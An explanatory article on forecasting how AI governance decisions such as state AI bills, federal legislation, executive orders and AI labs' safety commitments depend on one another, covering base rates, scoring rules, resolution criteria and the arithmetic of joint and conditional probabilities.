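# Forecasting how AI governance decisions respond to one another

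## What does it mean for AI governance decisions to respond to one another?

AI governance covers the rules that governments and companies set for building and using artificial intelligence. Its basic unit for a forecaster is the governance decision, a dated choice by a government or an AI lab that sets or changes those rules. AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Governance decisions include new laws, presidential orders and a lab's choice to withhold a model from release.

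The people who make AI governance decisions watch one another. A governor may sign a bill that borrows another state's wording, and a state legislature may weaken a law while a federal suit against it is pending. The probability of one decision therefore often depends on what has happened with another. A forecaster who treats each decision separately can get every probability about right and still badly misjudge how likely different combinations of decisions are.

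### The deciders

Legislatures pass bills, amend them or let them die. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the vote as one of the tech industry's setbacks.

Presidents and governors sign or veto the bills legislatures send them, and they also act alone. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, then voted 2 to 0 in July 2026 to seek comment on a draft policy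 statement. In the draft, the commission claimed that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Courts were also involved, because the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over Colorado's law.

AI labs also make governance decisions. Most large labs publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. In an earlier version of its framework, Anthropic promised to secure models above a certain level of capability well enough that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal them.

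### Four kinds of link

In the simplest case, one decision causes another. The text of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for AI developers, shows the influence of an earlier decision in California. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the exact wording of a weaker California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then bargained some stronger provisions back in. New York's law would read differently if California had passed nothing. Timing is much poorer evidence of a causal link. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) points out that New York's law also came a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, but that does not establish that the order provoked the signature.

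One decision can also make another less likely. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argued at a panel in December 2026 that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted. If he is right, a federal statute would make new state laws less likely, even if it left states free to pass them.

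Two decisions may instead have a common cause, an event that changes the chances of both. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in the House and the Senate and flipped six governorships. Many of the winning candidates had promised to act on data centers and digital surveillance. Suppose that in 2027 Congress passes an AI law and one of those six states passes another. The same voters would have made both laws more likely, but an observer might conclude that the state had followed Congress's example.

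Anticipation is harder to spot, because the response comes before the thing it responds to. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the two suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite removed many of the original safety and testing requirements. The legislature may have expected to lose in court and acted first, but it may also have changed its mind or listened to local employers. The order of events alone doesn't show which. If it did expect to lose, a forecaster who counts how often states repeal AI laws after losing in court would miss Colorado's response, because no court had ruled.

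Some decisions look linked only because both follow a trend. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025, an average of one every 2.8 days. Whenever a lab announced something that year, a state had probably just passed an AI law or was about to. Both kinds of decision were becoming more common as AI spread, so a chart would show them rising together. But someone who already knows how busy the year was learns nothing more about the labs from hearing that a particular state, such as Montana, has passed a bill.

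One way to sort these cases is to imagine blocking the first decision while leaving everything else unchanged. If California's law were blocked, New York's law would change. Blocking a federal law in 2027 would not affect the chances of a state law that grew out of the same election, or of one that merely belonged to a busy year. When a decision is made in anticipation of another, the expectation is what matters, so changing what Colorado did would have required withdrawing the lawsuits or persuading legislators that the state would win them.

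### Putting numbers on a decision

Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability, about seven in ten should happen. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened before. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about a bill might start at 12%. The past cases used to calculate a base rate are called the reference class, and a different class gives a different starting point. For example, bills that a governor publicly backs are presumably enacted more than 12% of the time.

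A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a state bill a 45% chance if Congress passes an AI law first, and 25% if Congress does not. The 20-point gap shows that she thinks the two decisions are linked, but not how. She may think a federal law would embolden the state, or only that a political climate that could produce one law would probably produce the other. A lobbyist who treats the 20 points as the effect of passing the federal law is assuming the first explanation, and could waste a lot of money if that is wrong.

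There are two common ways to judge forecasts once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The Brier score is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

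Calibration and the Brier score can disagree. If seven of ten bills pass, a forecaster who gave each one a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster, who gave 90% to the seven that passed and 10% to the three that failed, is less well calibrated because she was a little too cautious, but she scores 0.01 and her forecasts are more useful. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Somebody who gave 12% to every state AI bill of 2025 would have averaged about 0.10 without reading any of them, which looks better than 0.21 but reflects no skill. Comparing two forecasters by Brier score therefore makes sense only if they answered the same questions.

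### Four sources of forecasts

Prediction markets, forecasting platforms, expert panels and opinion polls all produce percentages, but these come from different people answering different questions. News stories tend to conflate them.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. In mid-May 2026, a contract on a federal AI law traded at 26 to 28 cents on the market Polymarket, according to the price tracker Orrery. If the contract pays one dollar, that price implies a probability of roughly 27%. The chance to make money gives traders a reason to forecast accurately, but it also tempts people who already know the outcome or can decide it, who in AI governance may include a senator or a lab's chief executive. Fortune (2026) reported in March on updated insider-trading policies at Polymarket and its rival Kalshi.

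Users of a forecasting platform submit probabilities, which the platform combines, and it scores each user later. Metaculus is one such platform and uses no betting. By late July 2026, 820 people had forecast its question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, and their combined probability was 21%. The line between markets and platforms is blurred, as Manifold runs as a market but uses play money.

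Expert panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, survey people chosen for their knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, reviews that panel and other surveys. It covers when AI will match human abilities rather than how governments will respond, but its warning about question wording applies to both. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which sounds nearly the same. If wording can shift specialists' forecasts by 69 years in their own field, answers to a loosely worded question about Congress deserve little trust.

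An opinion poll usually asks people what they want or care about. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure is a share of voters rather than a probability, although it may well be a reason to raise one's estimate of the chance that Congress will act.

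### Making "AI gets regulated" answerable

The question "Will the US regulate AI in 2026?" cannot be scored, because two careful people could look at the same year and give opposite answers. Resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event counts as having happened, prevent most such disagreements. They have to specify who must act, what kind of act is enough, the deadline, and how to handle awkward cases.

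Several such questions were open during 2026. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* contains the criteria for the Metaculus question, and Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* contains those for a Kalshi contract. A separate Manifold question was about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

| Question | What counts | What does not | Probability |
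|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 (Metaculus) | A law or executive order with at least one new safety requirement for private AI developers or deployers, such as incident reporting | Rules with no safety purpose | 21% (July 2026) |
| AI regulation becomes law by 1 January 2027 (Kalshi, via Solflare) | A statute that bans products using large language models, limits their training, bars certain uses of them or restricts trade in them | An executive order | 32% (March 2026) |
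| Federal preemption by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | A statute that expressly overrides state AI law, even narrowly | An executive order; an override that is only implied | 24% (March 2026) |

The first two questions sound alike but could easily resolve in opposite ways. If Congress only required labs to report safety incidents, the Metaculus question would probably resolve Yes, but the Kalshi contract would apparently resolve No because reporting is not on its list of restrictions. An executive order with binding safety tests would also make them resolve differently. The gap between 21% and 32% is therefore weak evidence of which forecasters were more optimistic, and the four months between the two readings weaken it further.

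The preemption question could resolve Yes without the states losing their power over AI, so the 24% is not the chance of that loss. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lawyers call this a preemptive floor, whereas a ceiling overrides stricter laws as well. A floor would seem to be enough for a Yes, because narrow preemption counts, but California and New York could keep any provisions more protective than the federal ones. Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* comes closer to measuring the chance that states lose their power, but it leaves its creator a judgment call, because an upheld court ruling or large enough funding penalties from the executive branch could also count.

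What a question excludes matters as much. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the US would enact substantive AI regulation before 2026. According to the question's background text, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, does not directly regulate AI systems, though many newspaper readers would have called it an AI law. Compound questions cause a different problem. State of AI, an annual report, predicted that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The first part came true in December 2025, while the second still depended on the courts. A forecaster who was sure of the order but doubtful about the Court's ruling had to combine both views in a single probability.

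It is harder to write forecasting questions about labs than about legislatures, because much of the language in labs' safety frameworks is vague. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, a LessWrong post, began as an attempt to ask whether labs would break their safety commitments, but found few commitments firm enough to break. Google DeepMind's framework described measures that "may" be applied, OpenAI promised to "focus our efforts" on solving a critical risk, and Anthropic used the word "unlikely" without giving a number.

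The post addresses this by defining the terms outside the frameworks. An action counts as a commitment if the text introduces it with "will", "shall" or "commit to" and makes it a baseline or a condition for going ahead. A company reneges if it formally retracts or weakens a commitment, or if credible evidence shows that it failed to carry one out, and doubtful cases go in the company's favor. These definitions are workable, but oddly they treat a lab that openly weakens its policy the same as one that a whistleblower catches ignoring it. A reader who cares mainly about honesty would want a separate question for each case.

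### What people want the forecasts for

The LessWrong post proposes four questions that give a fair idea of what people who work on AI policy want to know. One is whether the trust that appoints part of Anthropic's board will fill its seats with people who understand AI safety. Another is whether a lab will renege on a commitment once some company has a model that could give critical help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A third is whether, by the end of 2028, US law will require independent tests before a model's release and forbid release if the model crosses a danger threshold and fails further audits. The last is conditional on the third, and is whether such a law, if it exists, will also require auditors to test whether the model deceives them on purpose.

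The forecasts are meant to let campaigners for AI regulation check their political strategy against explicit odds, since a plan that depends on a law with a 5% chance of passing needs a backup. They are also meant to let people compare, once the questions resolve, whether forecasters did better by starting from base rates or from a theory of how AI develops.

Officials are the other intended audience, but Sarma and colleagues write that decisionmakers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a probability alone does not help them choose. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as what would happen under a particular investment or diplomatic course. This advice only partly works for governance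 decisions, because a conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of the condition. Suppose an official asks how likely a lab is to pause training if Congress passes a law. The forecast will include cases in which a serious accident caused both the law and the pause.

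## What base rates exist for AI laws and lab commitments?

Most state AI bills never become law. In *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, a Virginia Commonwealth University report, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn counted 888 bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 (16%) passed. CCIA's totals for 2025, cited earlier from Broadband Breakfast, give a rate of 11.6%. MultiState's public tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, gives 145 of 1,208 for the same year, or 12.0%. According to MultiState, which tracks legislation for paying clients, fewer than 15% of all state bills become law, so the rate for AI bills is fairly ordinary.

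By MultiState's count, states enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 145 in 2025. The number of bills grew faster, from 635 to 1,208, so the share that passed fell from 15.6% to 12.0%. This lower rate doesn't mean that legislators had turned against AI laws, since they enacted more of them. Forecasting the number of AI laws next year requires estimating both the number of bills and the passage rate.

### Checking the totals

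The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) keeps a widely cited tally. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn built their dataset from its annual summaries, so their 16% is not an independent check on it. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) puts NCSL's total for 2025 at over 1,000, while Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* quotes an NCSL employee telling legislators it was "over 1,200". Both figures are compatible with the CCIA and MultiState totals.

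The Virginia figures are less accurate for California. Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn count 8 approved AI bills in the state over six years, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists 18 AI laws by bill number that California enacted in 2024 alone, so the Virginia count misses at least ten. The national 16% may still be roughly right, because a dataset that misses successful bills probably misses failed ones too, but the dataset's rates for single states are much less reliable.

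Figures for 2026 are still provisional. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. If the second half of 2026 adds laws in the same proportion, the year will end with about 143, a little under 10% of the bills Engine counted. This rate is rough because the counts of laws and bills come from different organizations. It does allow for laws signed after the July count, such as the New York law on chatbots and children that the governor signed on 28 October (Associated Press, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026).

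### Why trackers disagree

The largest differences in the counts come from how each tracker defines an AI bill. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and study committees, as well as budget items that fund AI education. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found 210.

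| Source | Period | Bills | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn | 2019–2024 | 888 | 142 | 16.0% |
| MultiState | 2024 | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | 12.0% |
| CCIA, via Broadband Breakfast | 2025 | 1,134 | 131 | 11.6% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |

Sources also define "passed" differently. The Virginia total consists of 127 enacted bills and 15 "adopted" ones, which are presumably resolutions, such as a California measure endorsing a set of ethical principles for AI. Without the adopted ones, the rate is 14.3%. The Future of Privacy Forum counts a bill as a success once both chambers have passed it, even if the governor hasn't signed it yet.

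Counts of enacted laws also depend on their cutoff date. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) had 136 laws on 21 November 2025, nine fewer than its later total. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stopped at 30 September. New York's RAISE Act, one of the most important AI laws of the year, was still an unfinished bill in both counts because Governor Hochul did not sign it until December.

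Unfinished bills can badly distort a pass rate. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) looked at 386 bills as they stood on 20 October 2025. In its "responsible governance" group, 44 of 114 bills had passed, 6 had failed and 64 were still active. The pass rate is 39% if the active bills count as failures, and 88% if they are left out. Neither is a good estimate of the final rate, which is probably much closer to 39% because bills that pass often do so quickly, whereas bills with no chance of passing can sit in committee until the session ends.

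Some of those active bills carry over into the next year. According to MultiState, 44 states start the second year of a two-year session in 2026. Of these, 23 let bills carry over, while the other 21 require them to be reintroduced. CCIA's landscape report counts carryovers along with new bills. If a bill is introduced in 2025, carries over and passes in 2026, yearly counts will show two bills and one law, even though there was only one bill and it passed.

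### From introduction to signature

A bill's chances of becoming law improve with each vote it survives, so they are highest once it reaches the governor. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of its session, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed three. If "dozens" means at least 30, he vetoed at most one in ten.

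If governors elsewhere also sign 90% of the AI bills they receive, and 12% of all bills become law, then about 13% must reach a governor (0.12 ÷ 0.90 = 0.133). How the remaining losses divide between the two chambers depends on the share of bills that pass the first chamber, which we assume for illustration is one in four.

| Stage reached | Chance of becoming law | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
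| Introduced | 12% | State totals for 2025 |
| Passed one chamber | 48% | 12% ÷ 25%, an assumed share |
| Passed both chambers | 90% | California's vetoes in 2026 |
| Awaiting signature | About 90%, then adjusted for the governor | The same vetoes, plus what the governor has said |

The middle figure is the least certain because it depends on an assumption about how many bills clear a first chamber. If only one in five does, the figure becomes 60%. A forecaster can replace the assumption with a count from a tracker that records bills' stages, such as Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics in five states, or Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which follows chatbot bills as they advance through their first chambers.

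In California, the last two stages happen close together. The governor has 30 days after the session ends to sign or veto a bill, and any bill he ignores becomes law without his signature. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act during its 2025 session, but Governor Hochul negotiated over the text until December. The act became law with different text, so a 90% forecast would have looked good for the act in some form but wrong for the version the legislature passed.

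Governors also veto ambitious bills more often. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a sweeping 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models, and in 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept many chatbots away from children. In his three 2026 vetoes, he cited overbroad provisions and doubts about whether they could be carried out. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium on data centers. Industry requests for a veto seem to be weak evidence that one will follow. CCIA asked for vetoes of both the RAISE Act and Connecticut's broad 2026 AI law, and got neither.

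### Bills in Congress

The federal passage rate is much lower. Citing the Brennan Center's legislation tracker, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn report that members of Congress introduced over 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and that none became law. Members often introduce overlapping bills that leaders later combine, so this count overstates the number of separate failures.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft AI package, then split it up because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. If the combined bill became law, a tracker might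 record one success and eleven failures, even though all eleven proposals had been enacted. For Congress, it is therefore better to estimate the chance that any law with certain contents will pass by a certain date than to multiply a rate per bill by the number of bills.

Committee approval in Congress also does not guarantee a prompt floor vote. All eleven bills cleared committee but had not received a floor vote by mid-September. The most contested part of the package, the FRONTIER Act on the safety of advanced models, went to a different committee and had not yet had a hearing.

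### Delays after enactment

A signed law may take effect late or not at all. Colorado's legislature postponed enforcement of its 2024 AI Act to 30 June 2026 (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026), then replaced the act before that date. California moved the start of its AI Transparency Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

Hayden, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, found 33 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that placed duties specifically on AI developers or deployers. If the Colorado and California laws are both among them, at least 2 of the 33 (6%) have been delayed. The true share could be much higher, because these are two prominent cases rather than the results of a systematic search, and some of the laws have not yet reached their start dates.

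Delays also inflate the count of enacted laws. Colorado postponed its AI law by passing another bill in 2025, and a tracker with a broad definition would presumably count that bill as one more AI law. Anyone who uses enactments to measure how strictly states regulate AI would then count a delay as stricter regulation.

### Lab commitments and small samples

State bills come in the thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so any record of kept promises will be short. Suppose that eight labs made the same commitment and three kept it. (These numbers are invented to show the method and are not the labs' record.) The observed rate is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before dividing. With k successes in n cases, the estimate is:

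(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) = (3 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 40%

The adjustment makes little difference here, but it matters when every case has gone the same way. If none of the eight had kept the promise, the raw rate would be zero, implying that a kept promise is impossible, while Laplace's rule would give 10%.

The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any data, that every underlying rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After three successes and five failures, the same assumption gives a 95% probability that the rate lies between about 14% and 70%. That range is too wide to show whether labs usually keep or break their promises. The calculation also treats the labs as independent. If some of them copied a rival's decision, the eight labs provide less information than eight separate choices would, and the range should be wider.

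Forecasters can build what they already know into their starting assumption. One who believes, based on other industries, that companies usually keep promises that are easy to keep might add eight imaginary successes and two failures instead of one of each. The estimate would then be 11 ÷ 18, or 61%. With so few real cases, the starting assumption strongly affects the estimate, so forecasters should state theirs.

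The rule for scoring a promise also affects the base rate. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* proposed giving companies the benefit of the doubt. If two of the five broken promises in the example were doubtful cases, a scorer following that rule would count five of the eight promises as kept, and Laplace's rule would give 60% rather than 40%. Partial credit can also make an average misleading. An average score of 50% could mean that half the labs did everything they promised, or that every lab did half of what it promised and none fully kept the commitment.

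Four major state bills on the safety of the most advanced models have reached governors. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, but its successor SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all became law. Laplace's rule therefore gives the next such bill to reach a governor a 67% chance of becoming law, with a 95% range from about 28% to 95%. That range includes the 90% signing rate for AI bills in general, so four cases are too few to show that governors treat safety bills differently, though the veto of SB 1047 is a reason to suspect they do.

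### Choosing the reference class

A bill belongs to many reference classes at once, and their pass rates can differ enormously. In the Virginia data, compiled by the institute VCU RISE, New York passed 3 of 128 AI bills, or 2%, while Utah passed 89%, or 8 of 9. Republican-controlled legislatures produced 26% of the bills and 41% of the approvals, which implies a pass rate of about 25%, compared with about 13% under Democratic control.

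Of the three possible rates for a new Utah bill (12%, 25% and 89%), the state's own 89% is the most relevant, but it is based on only nine bills, and sponsors may have introduced only those they knew would pass. A sensible estimate would be somewhat below 89% and well above the national rate. New York's 2% needs an upward correction. Its legislators often file the same proposal in both chambers, as they did with the RAISE Act, which had both an Assembly number and a Senate number. If a tracker counts the two bills separately, it can record a failed bill even when the proposal becomes law.

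Narrowing the class by subject is usually worthwhile, as long as enough cases remain. CAID (2026), which tracks Colorado's legislation, found 108 bills that touched on AI but only 38 that were mainly about it. Of those 38, 13 (34%) became law, nearly three times the national rate for AI bills broadly defined. But some narrow categories have almost no history. Brennen reports that California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and that states enacted 14 more in the first half of 2026 from over 100 bills. At the end of 2025, a forecaster would have had only the first two laws to work from, too few to calculate a useful rate.

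By Hayden's figures, only 26 of the 136 laws in MultiState's November count directly regulated AI companies. Those 26 were about 2% of the 1,136 AI bills from 2025 in that count, but this isn't the passage rate for bills to regulate AI companies, because most of the 1,136 had other purposes. That rate should be calculated using only bills that would have directly regulated AI companies, and the Future of Privacy Forum's 210 bills are a closer match for that group.

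A base rate depends on the unit counted as much as on the reference class. In 2025 about 12% of AI bills became law, but Brennen found that 46 states (92%) enacted at least one. The 12% rate suits a question about a particular bill, and the 92% rate suits a question about whether a state will pass any AI law. Neither rate can be calculated from the other by simple multiplication, because the fates of bills in the same state are linked.

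### When an old rate stops working

Forecasters who use a base rate assume that the future will resemble the cases counted, so the rate becomes misleading after a structural break, meaning a change in the conditions that produced those cases. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws was plausibly such a break. Brennen found that the number of AI laws enacted by 1 July fell only from 121 to 109, but the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29.

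Legislative calendars may explain at least part of that second drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so up to four of the ten missing states may have had no session. Another ten of the states without a new AI law were still in session in July. The order may have deterred some legislatures, but a forecaster should compare 2026 with 2024 as well as 2025 before concluding that the trend has changed.

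The subjects of AI laws changed more clearly than the number of laws. Chatbot laws multiplied, while broad bills against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared. A forecaster using the overall rate would have predicted the total fairly accurately but badly misjudged how many laws would address each of these subjects.

The November 2026 midterm elections replaced many of the people whose decisions produced the old rates. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more states. The Virginia data compare different states rather than the same state before and after a change of party, so they are only weak evidence that these six states will now introduce more AI bills and pass a smaller share of them. Brennen's figures suggest a smaller effect. By July 2026, 69% of states under full Democratic control and 61% of those under full Republican control had enacted an AI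 law.

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, comfortable majorities but short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, says divided government leaves the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain. The record of no laws from 150 bills is out of date, but forecasts should still give it some weight.

One compromise is to keep the old cases but give them less weight. Laplace's rule applied to 0 of 150 yields 0.7% per bill. If a forecaster thinks each old bill should count as only a tenth of a case, the record shrinks to 0 of 15, and the estimate rises to 1 ÷ 17, or about 6%. The weight of a tenth is a judgment, but stating it lets others dispute it.

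Unlike an election, a serious AI incident leaves the same people in office but changes what they want, perhaps for only a few months. Its effect on the rate depends on who can act during that time. After an incident in July, California's legislature could still pass a bill before its session ended on 31 August. Most other legislatures would have adjourned for the year. Unless their states' leaders called a special session, as Colorado's did in 2025, their response would not be counted until the following spring.

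## How are the chances of linked decisions calculated?

A serious AI incident could raise the chances of a federal law and several state laws at once. To find the chance that two such laws both pass, a forecaster can multiply their separate probabilities only if the laws are independent, meaning that news about one would not change her estimate for the other. Otherwise, she has to model the link between them.

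### Joint and conditional probability

The joint probability of two events is the chance that both happen. Let F stand for a federal AI law and S for an AI law in a particular state. The conditional probability of S given F is their joint probability divided by the probability of F:

P(S given F) = P(F and S) ÷ P(F)

An earlier example had a forecaster who gave a state bill a 45% chance if Congress passed an AI law and 25% if it did not. The law of total probability combines those two figures into an overall forecast, weighting each by the chance of its condition. If she gives the federal law a 20% chance, then:

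P(S) = P(F) × P(S given F) + P(not F) × P(S given not F) = 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 29%

If she has also told a client that the bill has a 40% chance, at least one of her numbers must be wrong.

The separate probabilities of two events limit the chance that both happen, but rarely determine it exactly. That chance cannot exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, and it cannot be less than their sum minus 100%, or less than zero. Among the questions open in 2026, a federal AI safety law or order had a 21% chance and federal preemption had a 24% chance, so the chance of both could have been anything from 0 to 21%. Multiplying the two gives 5%, but that assumes they were unrelated, and a single bill could have done both. The range is narrower when both events are very likely. If two bills each have a 90% chance of passing, the chance that both pass is between 80% and 90%.

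The phi coefficient measures how strongly two yes/no events go together:

φ = [P(F and S) − P(F) × P(S)] ÷ √[P(F) × P(not F) × P(S) × P(not S)]

Phi is 0 for independent events, 1 if the two events always turn out the same way, and −1 if they always turn out opposite ways. A rare event and a common one cannot always turn out the same way, so their phi is always below 1. With probabilities of 22% and 52%, for instance, phi cannot exceed 0.51.

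### A common cause

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 30% chance of happening next year. An incident would make both a federal law and a state law more likely, but neither law affects the other. Within each row of the table, the two laws are independent, so the chance that both pass is the product of their individual chances.

| | Chance of this case | Federal law (F) | State law (S) | Both |
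|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 30% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| No incident | 70% | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Overall | | 22% | 52% | 14.8% |

The bottom row comes from the law of total probability. The federal law's figure, for example, is 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 10% = 22%. Multiplying the overall figures for the two laws, which assumes they are independent, gives an 11.4% chance of both. Accounting for the link between them gives 14.8%, almost a third higher, even though phi is only 0.16.

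The state law has a 67% chance of passing if the federal law passes (the 14.8% chance that both pass, divided by the 22% chance that the federal law passes) and a 48% chance if it does not. The forecasts differ because an incident makes both laws more likely, so the federal law's passage is evidence that one has happened, raising its probability from 30% to 68%. The federal law itself has no effect on the state's decision.

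Now suppose that the federal law discourages the state from passing its own. Some legislators decide that Congress has dealt with the problem, which cuts the chance of a state law by a fifth. The chance falls from 80% to 64% if there has been an incident, and from 40% to 32% if there hasn't.

The conditional forecasts for the state law are now 54% with the federal law and 48% without it. The federal law makes the state law less likely in every case, so the gap does not show the federal law's effect. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because most of the futures with a federal law also contain an incident, and the incident raises the chance of the state law more than the federal law lowers it.

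If someone could impose the federal law regardless of what else happened, the chance of an incident would stay at 30%, so the state law's chance would be 0.30 × 64% + 0.70 × 32% = 42%. If they blocked the federal law instead, the state law's chance would be 52%. Imposing the federal law therefore lowers the state law's chance by ten points, even though the conditional forecast for the state law is six points higher if the federal law passes than if it doesn't.

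Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they suit different people. If Congress has just passed the law, a company deciding whether to prepare for a state law as well should use 54%. A campaigner deciding whether to push for the federal law should compare 42% with 52%.

### Many states at once

Shared causes matter even more for totals. Suppose ten states each have a 12% chance of passing a certain kind of AI law. (The 12% matches the rate for all state AI bills in 2025, but the rest of the example is invented.) If the states are independent, the chance that none passes the law is 0.88 to the tenth power, or 28%. Now suppose instead that the national mood sets the same rate for all ten states, and that this rate is equally likely to be 2% or 22%. Each state still has a 12% chance overall, and the expected number of laws is still 1.2.

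| Number of states passing the law | Independent | Shared rate of 2% or 22% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% |
| One to three | 70% | 47% |
| Four or more | 2.4% | 7.9% |

Linking the decisions lowers the chance of at least one law from 72% to 55%, while the chance of four or more laws more than triples. A forecaster who assumed independence would therefore overestimate the chance of any law passing and badly underestimate the chance of many. The link between any two states is weak (a phi of about 0.09) and would be hard to detect, but it has a large effect on the total because ten states form 45 pairs.

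If the ten states share a rate, they provide only about as much information about the long-run rate as five or six independent states would.

Correlation can also mislead judges of forecasting contests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hidden fair coin that sets the odds for a series of other coins. If it lands heads, each of the others has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Before anyone sees a result, the right forecast for every coin is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. But a forecaster who always says two-thirds will average 0.22 if the hidden coin landed heads, and one who always says one-third will average the same if it landed tails. In a long enough series, one of these two will almost certainly beat the forecaster who says 50%, even though each has a worse expected score (0.28) before the hidden coin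 lands.

In a forecasting tournament, the answers to twenty questions about AI laws may all depend on one election or one incident. The winner may have guessed that one event correctly by luck, so judges should look at a forecaster's results over several years in which the answers depended on different events.

### Bayesian networks

When forecasters track more than a few events, they need an orderly way to record which ones affect which, such as a Bayesian network. Each event is a node, and arrows run to it from the events its probability directly depends on. Each node has a small table of conditional probabilities. In the common-cause example, one arrow runs from the incident to the federal law and another from the incident to the state law. If the federal law discourages the state from passing its own, a third arrow runs from the federal law to the state law.

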